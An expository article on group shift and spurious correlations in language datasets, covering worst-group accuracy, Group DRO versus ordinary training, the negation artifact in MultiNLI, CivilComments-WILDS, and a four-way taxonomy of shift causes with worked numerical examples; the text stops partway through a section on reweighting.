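# Spurious correlations and other causes of group shift in language datasets, and what benchmarks of them can show

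## Groups, group shift and worst-group accuracy

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as toxic or not toxic for an online comment, or contradiction or no contradiction for a pair of sentences. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its average accuracy on further examples from the same source. That average can be high even when the classifier fails on particular kinds of text, and it can fall when those kinds become more common. Researchers call such a change in proportions group shift, or subpopulation shift. Much of the work on group shift in language concerns words that happen to correlate with a label in the training data, and researchers disagree about how many of the failures those words explain.

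Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a toxicity classifier whose average accuracy hides its poor accuracy on a small group. They further trained DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on 269,038 comments that readers had posted under online articles. The classifier was right on 92.2% of the test comments, but on only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. This group makes up just 520 of the 133,782 test comments, so the classifier's 220 or so mistakes on it lower the average by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

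These figures don't establish what caused the gap. The classifier may have learned to associate certain identities with certain labels. But toxic comments are also rare in this dataset, and accuracy on them was lower, whatever they mentioned. When Koh and colleagues showed the model toxic comments as often as non-toxic ones, without using any information about identities, accuracy on the worst group they tracked rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, and average accuracy fell by 2.4 points. They also note that annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention some identities, in which case part of the gap would remain under any training method.

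### Groups as parts of a mixture

Here, an attribute is any property of an input other than its label, such as containing a negation word or mentioning a religion. A group is a set of examples that share an attribute value, a label, or both. For example, "toxic comments" and "toxic comments that mention Islam" are both groups. Researchers choose the groups. In the toxicity test, Koh and colleagues combined each of eight identities with each of the two labels.

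The standard definition of group shift treats the data as a mixture. Each group $g$ has its own distribution $P_g$ over texts and labels. In the notation of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, the data in training and the data in use are then

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

The weight $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$ in training, and $\beta_g$ is its share in use. Each set of weights adds up to one, and group shift means that the two sets differ. The formula makes the strong assumption that the distribution within each group, $P_g$, is the same in training and in use. For example, it assumes that toxic comments about Islam in use come from the same distribution as those in the training data. The formula also assumes that every example belongs to exactly one group, which is not quite true of the toxicity data,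 where a comment can mention two identities or none.

Under this definition, average accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by that group's weight. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. In an invented case, a model labels pairs of sentences as contradictory or not, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never".

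| Group | Share in training | Share in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | 45% | 25% | 98% |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| No contradiction, negation word | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| No contradiction, no negation word | 45% | 25% | 98% |

When the groups have the same shares as in training, the model's average accuracy is 94.2%. It would be 79% with equal shares and 63.8% if the common and rare groups swapped shares. The model's accuracy on each kind of pair is the same in all three cases.

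The same happens with real data, even when the groups are just the labels. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined the predictions of eight language models on TREC, a set of questions that a classifier sorts into six types. They resampled the test set to progressively increase the share of the hardest question type for the models. When the models were weighted for average performance, as is usual, accuracy averaged 71.3% across all the mixes and fell to 67.1% when only the hardest type remained.

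### Worst-group accuracy

A developer rarely knows the weights $\beta_g$ in advance. One way round this is to report the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g.$$

An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so a model with a worst-group accuracy of 60% will be right at least 60% of the time on any mixture of the same groups. This holds only for the groups that someone has defined, and only if the distribution of data within each group stays the same. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a less strict measure, adjusted accuracy, which is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. In the invented example, this is the 79%.

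Marchenko and Somov (2026) write in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* that worst-group accuracy became the usual target of this research after the publication of the WILDS benchmark and the Group DRO training method. It is still useful to measure on current systems. When Cetinkaya and colleagues ran their eight language models on the same toxicity data, again with ordinary weighting, the ensemble classified 70.1% of comments correctly overall and 56.8% in the worst group.

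Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. An accuracy of 57% on 520 comments has a standard error of about two points, and taking the lowest of sixteen such estimates tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is too low by chance. Marchenko and Somov quantify the effect of this noise when a researcher tries many prompts on a language model and reports the best. Even if no prompt is really better than the one the researcher started with, the best of them will appear to bring a gain. This illusory gain was about three times as large in worst-group accuracy as in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two labels) over the whole test. A difference of a point or two between two methods' worst-group accuracies is therefore very weak evidence by itself that one method is better.

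### Training for the average and training for the worst group

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

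Empirical risk minimization (ERM) weights every example equally, so each group counts in proportion to its share $\alpha_g$. The case for ERM assumes that texts and labels follow the same joint distribution in training and testing, as *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) spells out, but group shift breaks this assumption.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, proposed to minimise a different quantity, the worst-group risk:

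$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is designed to minimise a model's worst expected loss over every possible mixture of the groups. This equals the loss on the single worst group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. Group DRO therefore minimises the largest group loss on the training data. Each training example needs a group label, but the finished model takes only the text as input.

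In practice the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to one. It computes the loss on examples from a group, updates the weights, and then changes the model's parameters by a step whose size is proportional to that group's weight. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, write the weight update as

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta \mathcal{L}_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta \mathcal{L}_{g'})},$$

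where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the current loss on group $g$ and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose two groups start with a weight of one half each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.01. One update barely moves anything: the harder group goes from 50% to 50.25%. But the updates compound, and after a hundred of them at the same losses the harder group has 73% of the weight. The model's parameters then respond mostly to that group, its loss falls, and once the two losses are equal the weights stop moving. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a cruder version as the rough idea, in which each step trains on the worst group alone. Sagawa and colleagues preferred gradual weights because they made training more stable.

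Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training example in every group, because all the losses are then close to zero and there is no worst group left to prioritize. Sagawa and colleagues found this with photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the attribute was gender. When they trained to convergence, Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. When they stopped training early, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%. A comparison between the two methods is therefore not very informative unless something keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

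The other problem is that a group can have a high loss even when the model performs well on it. In speech recognition with one group per language, Bartelds and colleagues found that Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its many long recordings produced high losses, although recognition of Spanish was already among the best. In a toxicity dataset, comments that annotators cannot agree on would probably also raise a group's weight, even though more training on them would not help.

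One can also keep the objective and change the shares $\alpha_g$, by collecting or resampling data until the groups are equal in size. Exact equality seems unnecessary. In a theoretical model with two attributes, Pan and colleagues calculated an adjusted accuracy of 0.921 for equal shares, and a tenth of the mixtures they tried scored above 0.918.

### Why ERM learns a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is an association between an attribute and a label that holds in the training data but that there is no reason to expect when the model is used. The training data alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a correlation is spurious. Researchers also define the term differently. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) collects several definitions from language research, including one that counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

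In text, the features suspected of being spurious are usually surface features, which can be read directly from the words or form of a text. Examples include the presence of a word from a given list, the text's length, and the number of words two sentences share. Negation words and word overlap are the familiar examples in natural language inference, and *UNMASK* (2026) treats such regularities as a known hazard of datasets written by crowdworkers.

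The invented negation data show why ERM ends up relying on a cue like this. The rule "contradiction if there is a negation word" is right on 900 of the 1,000 training pairs. Suppose that at some stage of training, a rule that actually compares the two meanings is right on 85% of pairs in every group. The negation rule then has the higher average accuracy, 90% to 85%. If the four groups are equally common when the model is used, the negation rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the comparison rule's stays at 85%. Worst-group accuracy would have favored the comparison rule from the start, 85% to 0%, because the negation rule is wrong on every pair in two of the four groups.

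A model can rely on the cue even when the cue is no more accurate than the real feature. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that when an attribute correlates strongly with the label, ERM will favour it if it is easier to learn. The survey connects this with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns over complex ones. There is some direct evidence that models learn the cue first, though it comes from images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that, on photographs of birds, the part of the model's output that came from the background settled much sooner than the part that came from the bird. It also proves that a simplified network learns the cue first if the cue is strong and reliable enough compared with the real feature.

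Further training often does not correct this, even though the 100 exceptions still produce a loss. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggests that this is because a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one. The paper hypothesises that training favours whichever solution needs the least memorising. If the cue is less noisy than the real feature, a network that follows the cue has fewer examples to memorise than one that follows the real feature. The network then fits its training data perfectly, but what it has memorised about those 100 pairs does not help with new ones. Researchers often call the groups that follow the cue majority groups and the exceptions minority groups, as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) does.

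### Changes that are not group shift

When the groups in the invented data go from their training shares to equal shares, the proportion of contradictions among pairs with a negation word drops from 90% to 50%, although every pair's label stays the same. A correlation that breaks because group shares change is a case of group shift, and the mixture formula applies to it.

The formula does not cover changes within a group. Online insults change over time, so next year's toxic comments about a religion may use words that this year's do not. $P_g$ itself would then be different, and good worst-group accuracy on the old comments would not guarantee good accuracy on the new ones. Koh and colleagues mention this shift but did not study it, because most of their comments date from a span of about a year.

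Group shift also does not cover a change in the labelling rule, where the same text receives a different label and $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the text, therefore changes. Moderators on one site might mark a joke as toxic that moderators on another allow, and a model given only the joke cannot match both labels. A borderline case arises when two groups of annotators apply different rules and nothing in the text reveals which group labelled it. A change in the groups' weights alone can then change which label is more likely for that text.

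Researchers disagree about what causes most of the failures. The work of Sagawa and colleagues reflects the view that spurious correlations cause many of the worst ones, and that researchers should name a known correlation, such as negation with contradiction, and test against it. Yang and colleagues hold that group shift has several distinct causes, including rare labels, rare attributes and attributes missing from training, and that a remedy for one may not help with another. A more sceptical view is that language features do not divide into spurious and genuine ones, because a word like "never" is often part of what makes two sentences contradict each other.

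## The case for testing one known correlation at a time

When a classifier does worse on new data, the drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a correlation that earlier research has found in a dataset, such as negation words going with contradiction. They then form a group for each combination of attribute and label. This kind of test is a named-attribute benchmark. A model that relies on the correlation should do badly in the groups where the correlation fails. Anyone can count those groups and compare a new training method with older ones on the same examples.

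Researchers also had a technical reason to name the groups. Robust training requires a set of distributions on which the model should perform well. If that set is very broad, such as every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, the model may lose accuracy by guarding against cases that will never occur. Knowing one correlation lets researchers narrow the set to mixtures of a few groups.

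### How negation came to signal contradiction

In natural language inference, the first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the two best-known datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Each worker saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

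Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether this procedure leaves clues to the labels in the hypotheses. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occur. If the hypotheses held no clues, the classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of the main MultiNLI test set. The paper calls the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts.

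To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero when a word and a label are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" scored high for contradiction, probably because negating a statement is a quick way to contradict it. For example, one worker contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. Workers also replaced "dogs" with "animals" to write something that had to be true, and added a purpose or a cause to write something that might be true. They used "sleeping" to contradict whatever activity a caption described. Some of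 these habits may come from the SNLI instructions, which used the words "animals" and "outdoors" in a worked example.

Data from another source support this explanation. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes hypotheses made from questions about films and their right or wrong answers, so nobody had to invent a false sentence. In these data, negation words were not among the words most typical of pairs without entailment. The association therefore seems to depend on how people wrote the hypotheses, and a model that relies on it could make errors on text from other sources.

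Models pick up the association between negation and contradiction. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4% of SNLI pairs with a negation were contradictions, against 33.3% by chance. It also found that InferSent, a sentence-encoding model, tended to answer "contradiction" when only one of the two sentences had a negation.

Gururangan and colleagues also measured how much the artifacts inflated accuracy. They called a test pair easy if the classifier that saw no premises got it right, and hard if it did not. The best of three leading models of the time scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard pairs have no single cause in common, so a model that improves on them might have stopped using negation, sentence length or any other clue, and the score would not show which.

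Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing artifacts across labels, because they didn't think deleting the easy pairs would solve the problem. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. They pointed out that artifacts skew the proportions of the data without making any individual example wrong. Worst-group accuracy applies a similar idea to evaluation, because each combination of negation and label counts equally, however many examples it has.

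### The six groups of MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues turned this one artifact into a benchmark. They marked a MultiNLI pair as negated if its hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and ignored negation in the premise. Three labels, each with or without negation, make six groups. The training counts below come from *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which used the same training and test split.

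| Label | Without negation word | With negation word | Share of negated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,605 | 11,303 | 76.2% |
| Neutral | 66,401 | 1,998 | 13.5% |
| Entailment | 67,335 | 1,533 | 10.3% |
| All | 191,341 | 14,834 | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues give the size of the smallest group as 1,521 instead of 1,533, which makes no practical difference.

The three labels are almost equally common among the 206,175 pairs, so a gap between the groups can't come from one label being rare overall, as it partly could in the toxicity data. Negated pairs are contradictions about 2.3 times as often as they would be if negation and label were unrelated, a PMI of 0.82. This correlation is strong, but only 7% of pairs contain one of the four negation words. Labeling those pairs "contradiction" and all others "entailment" would be correct for 38% of the training data, compared with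 33% for giving every pair the same label.

The small groups also required a new split of the data. MultiNLI's official test labels are not public, and the online leaderboard that uses them doesn't show accuracy per group. The public development set holds only about 5% of the data. By a rough calculation, it would contain about 150 entailed pairs with a negation word, and an accuracy of 66% on them would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the training and development sets, shuffled them, and used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. This leaves about 900 such pairs in the test set and cuts the standard error to about 1.5 points, but it also makes the training set only about half its usual size.

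### Ordinary training and Group DRO on MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 pre-trained language model, with ERM and with Group DRO over the six groups. They trained with each method for 20 epochs (passes over the training data), and again for only three.

| Training | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 epochs | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
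| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| ERM, 3 epochs | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Ordinary training left a gap of about 17 points between the average and the worst group, however long it ran. The gap appears roughly where one would expect from the known correlation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which uses the same division of the data, reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. A model that took negation as a sign of contradiction would get many of these wrong.

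After three epochs, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11.7 points, a gain much too large to be noise, and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. After 20 epochs, the gain was less than a point, because BERT had by then fitted nearly every training pair, as the image network had with the celebrity photographs. Accuracy on the worst group was 99.0% in training and 66.4% in testing, so the model generalised poorly to that group. After three epochs, the gap between training and test accuracy was 6 points instead of 33.

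At the time, this was a finding about regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Researchers commonly trained image models until they fitted all their training data, because average accuracy didn't suffer. BERT's makers had already recommended about three epochs, so stopping early was ordinary practice for that model. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty on large parameters. On the celebrity photographs, it brought Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, nearly as high as early stopping did. For text, they tried seven strengths of the penalty on BERT, and none clearly improved on having no penalty.

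Zhou and colleagues later found a similar gain from Group DRO with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT. They split the four negation words into two sets, which made nine groups. Over five runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 70.8% with ERM and 77.9% with Group DRO.

### The groups of CivilComments-WILDS

The other standard text benchmark is CivilComments-WILDS, the toxicity data Koh and colleagues used to train DistilBERT. Each of its 16 groups pairs one of the two labels with a mention of one of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions.

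These groups overlap, unlike MultiNLI's. A toxic comment about Black women, for example, belongs to both "toxic, Black" and "toxic, female". In evaluation, the comment can count towards the accuracy of both groups. But the basic form of Group DRO requires each training example to have one group, so anyone who uses it here has to decide how to assign comments that belong to more than one.

One solution is to ask only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, which gives four groups that don't overlap. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions. The smallest training group has 1,003 comments when the identities are kept separate and 12,731 when they are pooled. The larger groups give steadier estimates, but pooling can hide poor accuracy on comments about one religion. Two papers that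 report worst-group accuracy on CivilComments may therefore have measured it on different groups.

CivilComments also isolates its cause less well than MultiNLI, because it has eight attributes instead of one and toxic comments are rare whatever they mention. The argument for testing a known cause therefore applies mainly to MultiNLI. CivilComments adds a task that websites face, with groups whose members care how they are treated.

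### The same two benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose new training methods still use these datasets. Park and colleagues tested theirs on four image datasets and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and call all six "widely adopted benchmarks". *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses the same two text datasets. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CivilComments as its only text benchmark.

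The models have changed little as well. Both 2025 papers fine-tuned BERT, which was then seven years old. Experiments on a small model take little compute to repeat and are easy to compare with earlier work, but their results may not apply to the far larger language models now in use.

The two 2025 methods differ in their use of group labels. Park and colleagues use them during training. They average the model's internal representations of each group, find the direction in which groups with the same label but different attributes differ, and penalise the classifier for relying on that direction. Ye and colleagues use no group labels. They estimate the model's uncertainty about each prediction, then retrain its last layer on held-out data, giving more weight to the misclassified examples with higher uncertainty. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

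| Source | Training method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | ERM | 66.8% | 63.7% |
| Park and colleagues | Group DRO | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| Park and colleagues | Their method | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | ERM | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | Their method | 74.5% | 80.2% |

The MultiNLI figures for ERM, including Sagawa and colleagues' 66.0%, are within two points of each other, so the failure is easy to reproduce and a new method has a stable baseline to beat. For CivilComments, the two papers' ERM figures are six points apart, and their average accuracies are 85.4% and 92.6%. The table therefore does not show that Ye and colleagues' method beats Park and colleagues' by six points on toxicity.

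A shared test can also reveal a lack of progress. Park and colleagues' method beat Group DRO on MultiNLI by 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 over three runs. Neither method scored higher than the 77.7% that Group DRO reached in its original paper. Methods may have improved more in how little information they need. Group labels take a lot of work to produce, because someone or something has to mark the attribute in every training example. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, two other methods that used no group labels at all reached 70.2% and 70.8% on MultiNLI, while theirs reached 74.5%. Researchers can measure this progress only because the test data have group labels.

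### What a gain on a known correlation supports

Since the groups follow from a stated cause, a researcher can also change only how training uses that cause. Zhou and colleagues did this with Group DRO by merging the training groups into three while keeping the data, the model and the nine test groups the same. The first group held all pairs without negation, the second held contradictions containing "no" or "never" along with neutral and entailed pairs containing "nobody" or "nothing", and the third held the remaining negated pairs. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 77.9% to 69.7%, slightly below ERM's 70.8%.

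The group with the "no" and "never" contradictions had 10,363 pairs, and 9,897 of them were contradictions. Group DRO can only raise the weight of a whole group, so raising the weight of the 466 exceptions also raised the weight of the 9,897 pairs that teach the model to associate negation with contradiction. Group DRO's gain therefore depended on training groups that separated the exceptions from the pairs that fit the correlation.

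Zhou and colleagues explain this with an ideal distribution in which every combination of attribute and label is equally common. Let $T(X)$ be the most compact summary of a text that keeps everything relevant to the label under that distribution. A model's own summary $T'(X)$ then contains spurious features if

$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T'(X) \mid T(X)) > 0,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The condition means that someone who knew $T(X)$ would still be unsure about part of $T'(X)$. Their example is "Don't worry" and "Be calm", which mean much the same although only one contains a negation. When each group has one label and one attribute value, some mixture of the groups equals the ideal distribution, so Group DRO prepares the model for it. With the three merged groups, no mixture does.

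Results like these support the narrow claim that a method reduces the harm of this correlation in this dataset for this model. Even that claim holds only if models fail on the negated pairs because they rely on negation. The results don't show whether the method helps groups that nobody has named.

A remedy that works on some datasets can fail on another. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which samples every group equally often during training. On MultiNLI, it draws an entailed pair with a negation word about 44 times as often as one without. Equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on photographs of birds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on the celebrity photographs. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, so tests on photographs alone could have led someone to recommend it for text by mistake. The drop apparently occurred because the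 model concentrated too much on the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling keeps a rare group's weight high even after the model has learned that group, whereas Group DRO adjusts its weights.

Testing only one correlation also leaves others unmeasured. A rule that uses only the four negation words is right on 38% of the MultiNLI training pairs, while the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone was right on 54% of the test pairs. A model could stop using these words as a shortcut and still exploit most of the clues to the label in the crowdworkers' sentences.

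## The case that group shift has several statistical causes

A model can do badly on a group for reasons other than a spurious correlation. A toxicity classifier may fail on comments about religion because it saw few or none of them in training. It may also miss toxic comments on every subject because few of its training comments were toxic. Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of group shift: spurious correlation; attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer than others in training; class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others; and unseen attributes, which are absent from training but present in use. If they are right, a good result on the negation test is evidence about only one of the four.

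The types are easiest to tell apart in small invented datasets. Each row below describes a training set of 1,000 comments where the attribute is whether a comment mentions religion.

| Type of shift | Mention, toxic | Mention, not toxic | No mention, toxic | No mention, not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Attribute imbalance | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
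| Class imbalance | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Unseen attribute | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Suppose all four groups are equally common when the classifier is in use. Only the spurious-correlation data contain a misleading cue, because 80% of the comments that mention religion are toxic, against 20% of the others. Under attribute imbalance, half of the comments are toxic whether or not they mention religion, but only 100 comments mention it. Under class imbalance, 10% of the comments are toxic whether or not they mention religion.

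### Three terms in a prediction

Yang and colleagues derive their types from Bayes' rule. They assume that an input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which carry the label and stay the same everywhere, and an attribute $a$, which does not. The probability of label $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}, a)} \, P(y).$$

The chain rule of probability splits the numerator into $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ and the denominator into $P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$. Pairing the factors gives

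$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

The core term is the pointwise mutual information between the core features and the label, without the logarithm. The attribute term is above one when, among texts with the same core features, the attribute is more common in those with this label than it is overall. The class term is the label's share of the data.

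In this scheme, spurious correlation inflates the attribute term for one label, so the model becomes too confident of that label whenever the attribute is present. Class imbalance shrinks the class term for the rare label, so the model predicts that label less often than it should. Yang and colleagues say that attribute imbalance also affects the attribute term, making the model less confident on rare attribute values. For an unseen attribute, they say only that the model must learn core features good enough to work without it.

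One can check this with numbers. Take a comment whose core features occur in 30% of toxic comments and 10% of the others, and assume that toxic comments about religion are toxic in the same ways as the rest. It is easiest to work with odds, because dividing the formula for "toxic" by the formula for "not toxic" cancels both denominators:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid x)}{P(\text{not} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{toxic})}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{not})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid \text{toxic})}{P(a \mid \text{not})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{not})}.$$

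The first ratio is 3. With equal groups, the other two ratios are 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the correct prediction is a 75% chance that the comment is toxic. In the spurious-correlation data, a mention of religion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the absence of a mention divides them by 4. In the class-imbalance data, the last ratio is 1/9.

| Training data | Chance of toxic, with a mention | Chance of toxic, without a mention |
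|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 75% | 75% |
| Spurious correlation | 92% | 43% |
| Attribute imbalance | 75% | 75% |
| Class imbalance | 25% | 25% |
| Unseen attribute | undefined | 75% |

The spurious correlation makes a classifier miss the comment if it does not mention religion. It also causes false alarms: a comment with core odds of 1 to 3 is probably harmless, but if it mentions religion, the classifier assigns it a 57% chance of being toxic. Class imbalance makes the classifier miss the comment whether or not it mentions religion.

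The row for attribute imbalance contains no error, which is a problem for the derivation. Religion comes up in 10% of both toxic and non-toxic comments, so the attribute term is exactly one. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the term equals one for any attribute unrelated to the label. A rare attribute also could not lower the probability of every label at once, since those probabilities have to add up to one. For the unseen attribute, the term is zero divided by zero.

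A smaller problem is that the denominator of the core term, $P(x_{\text{core}})$, depends on how common each label is, a problem the odds do not have. Yang and colleagues set the core term aside on the grounds that the core features don't change. In the example, however, the core term for "toxic" is 1.5 when the labels are balanced and 2.5 when a tenth of comments are toxic, although the toxic comments are the same.

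The formula therefore accounts for two of the four types. It describes an ideal classifier that knows the training distribution exactly and so loses no accuracy when an attribute is rare. A real classifier has to learn from 100 comments about religion, and its errors on that topic are estimation errors. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) makes the difference clearer with a similar scheme for images. It writes the joint distribution of label and attribute as $P(y \mid a)\,P(a)$. Spurious correlation changes $P(y \mid a)$, whereas rare and unseen attributes change only $P(a)$. The paper treats an unseen attribute as the extreme case of a rare one.

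### Measuring the types in a dataset

Real datasets usually mix the types, so Yang and colleagues measure how much of each a dataset contains. For spurious correlation they use the mutual information between attribute and label, $I(A;Y)$, which is the average pointwise mutual information over the dataset. For the two kinds of imbalance they use entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \log P(y)$, which is highest when all values are equally common. They normalise both to lie between zero and one:

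$$\text{norm } I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}, \qquad \text{norm } H(Y) = \frac{H(Y)}{\log |\text{supp}(Y)|}.$$

Here $|\text{supp}(Y)|$ is the number of possible labels. The entropy of the attribute has the same form, and low values mean strong imbalance.

In the spurious-correlation data, each of the two common groups has a share of 0.4, but the share would be 0.25 if attributes and labels were independent. The ratio is 0.4/0.25, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.678. For each of the two rare groups, the ratio is 0.1/0.25, and its logarithm is −1.322. The average weighted by group share is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or about 0.28. The attribute and label entropies are both 1, so normalising doesn't change this value.

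| Training data | Normalised mutual information | Normalised entropy, attribute | Normalised entropy, label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Class imbalance | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Unseen attribute | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy in the last row is zero only because "mention" is counted as a possible value, even though no training comment has it. Counting only the values in the training data would give one value, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Yang and colleagues avoid this by separately checking whether any group in the test data is missing from training.

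Normalised mutual information can make a strong cue look weak if the cue is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments mention religion and all 50 are toxic, while 450 of the other 950 are toxic. A mention then predicts the label perfectly, yet normalised mutual information is only 0.08. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, another measure of association that runs from zero to one, and it is 0.6 for the spurious-correlation data, compared with 0.28 for normalised mutual information. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a harmful cue in MultiNLI, which they class under attribute imbalance, or in CivilComments, which they class under both attribute and class imbalance.

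The measures also don't capture whether a model can detect the attribute in the input. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most attributes in their datasets to be easy to detect. That is surely right when the attribute is the presence of a listed word, but less obvious when it is something like an author's age.

### What reweighting can correct

The usual statistical remedy for a difference between training and use is to weight each training example by how much more common it is in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the weighted loss as

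$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x_i, y_i)}{P_{\text{train}}(x_i, y_i)}\; \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

which on average equals the loss in use. If only the group shares differ, everything inside a group cancels and the weight is simply $\beta_g/\alpha_g$, the group's share in use divided by its share in training.

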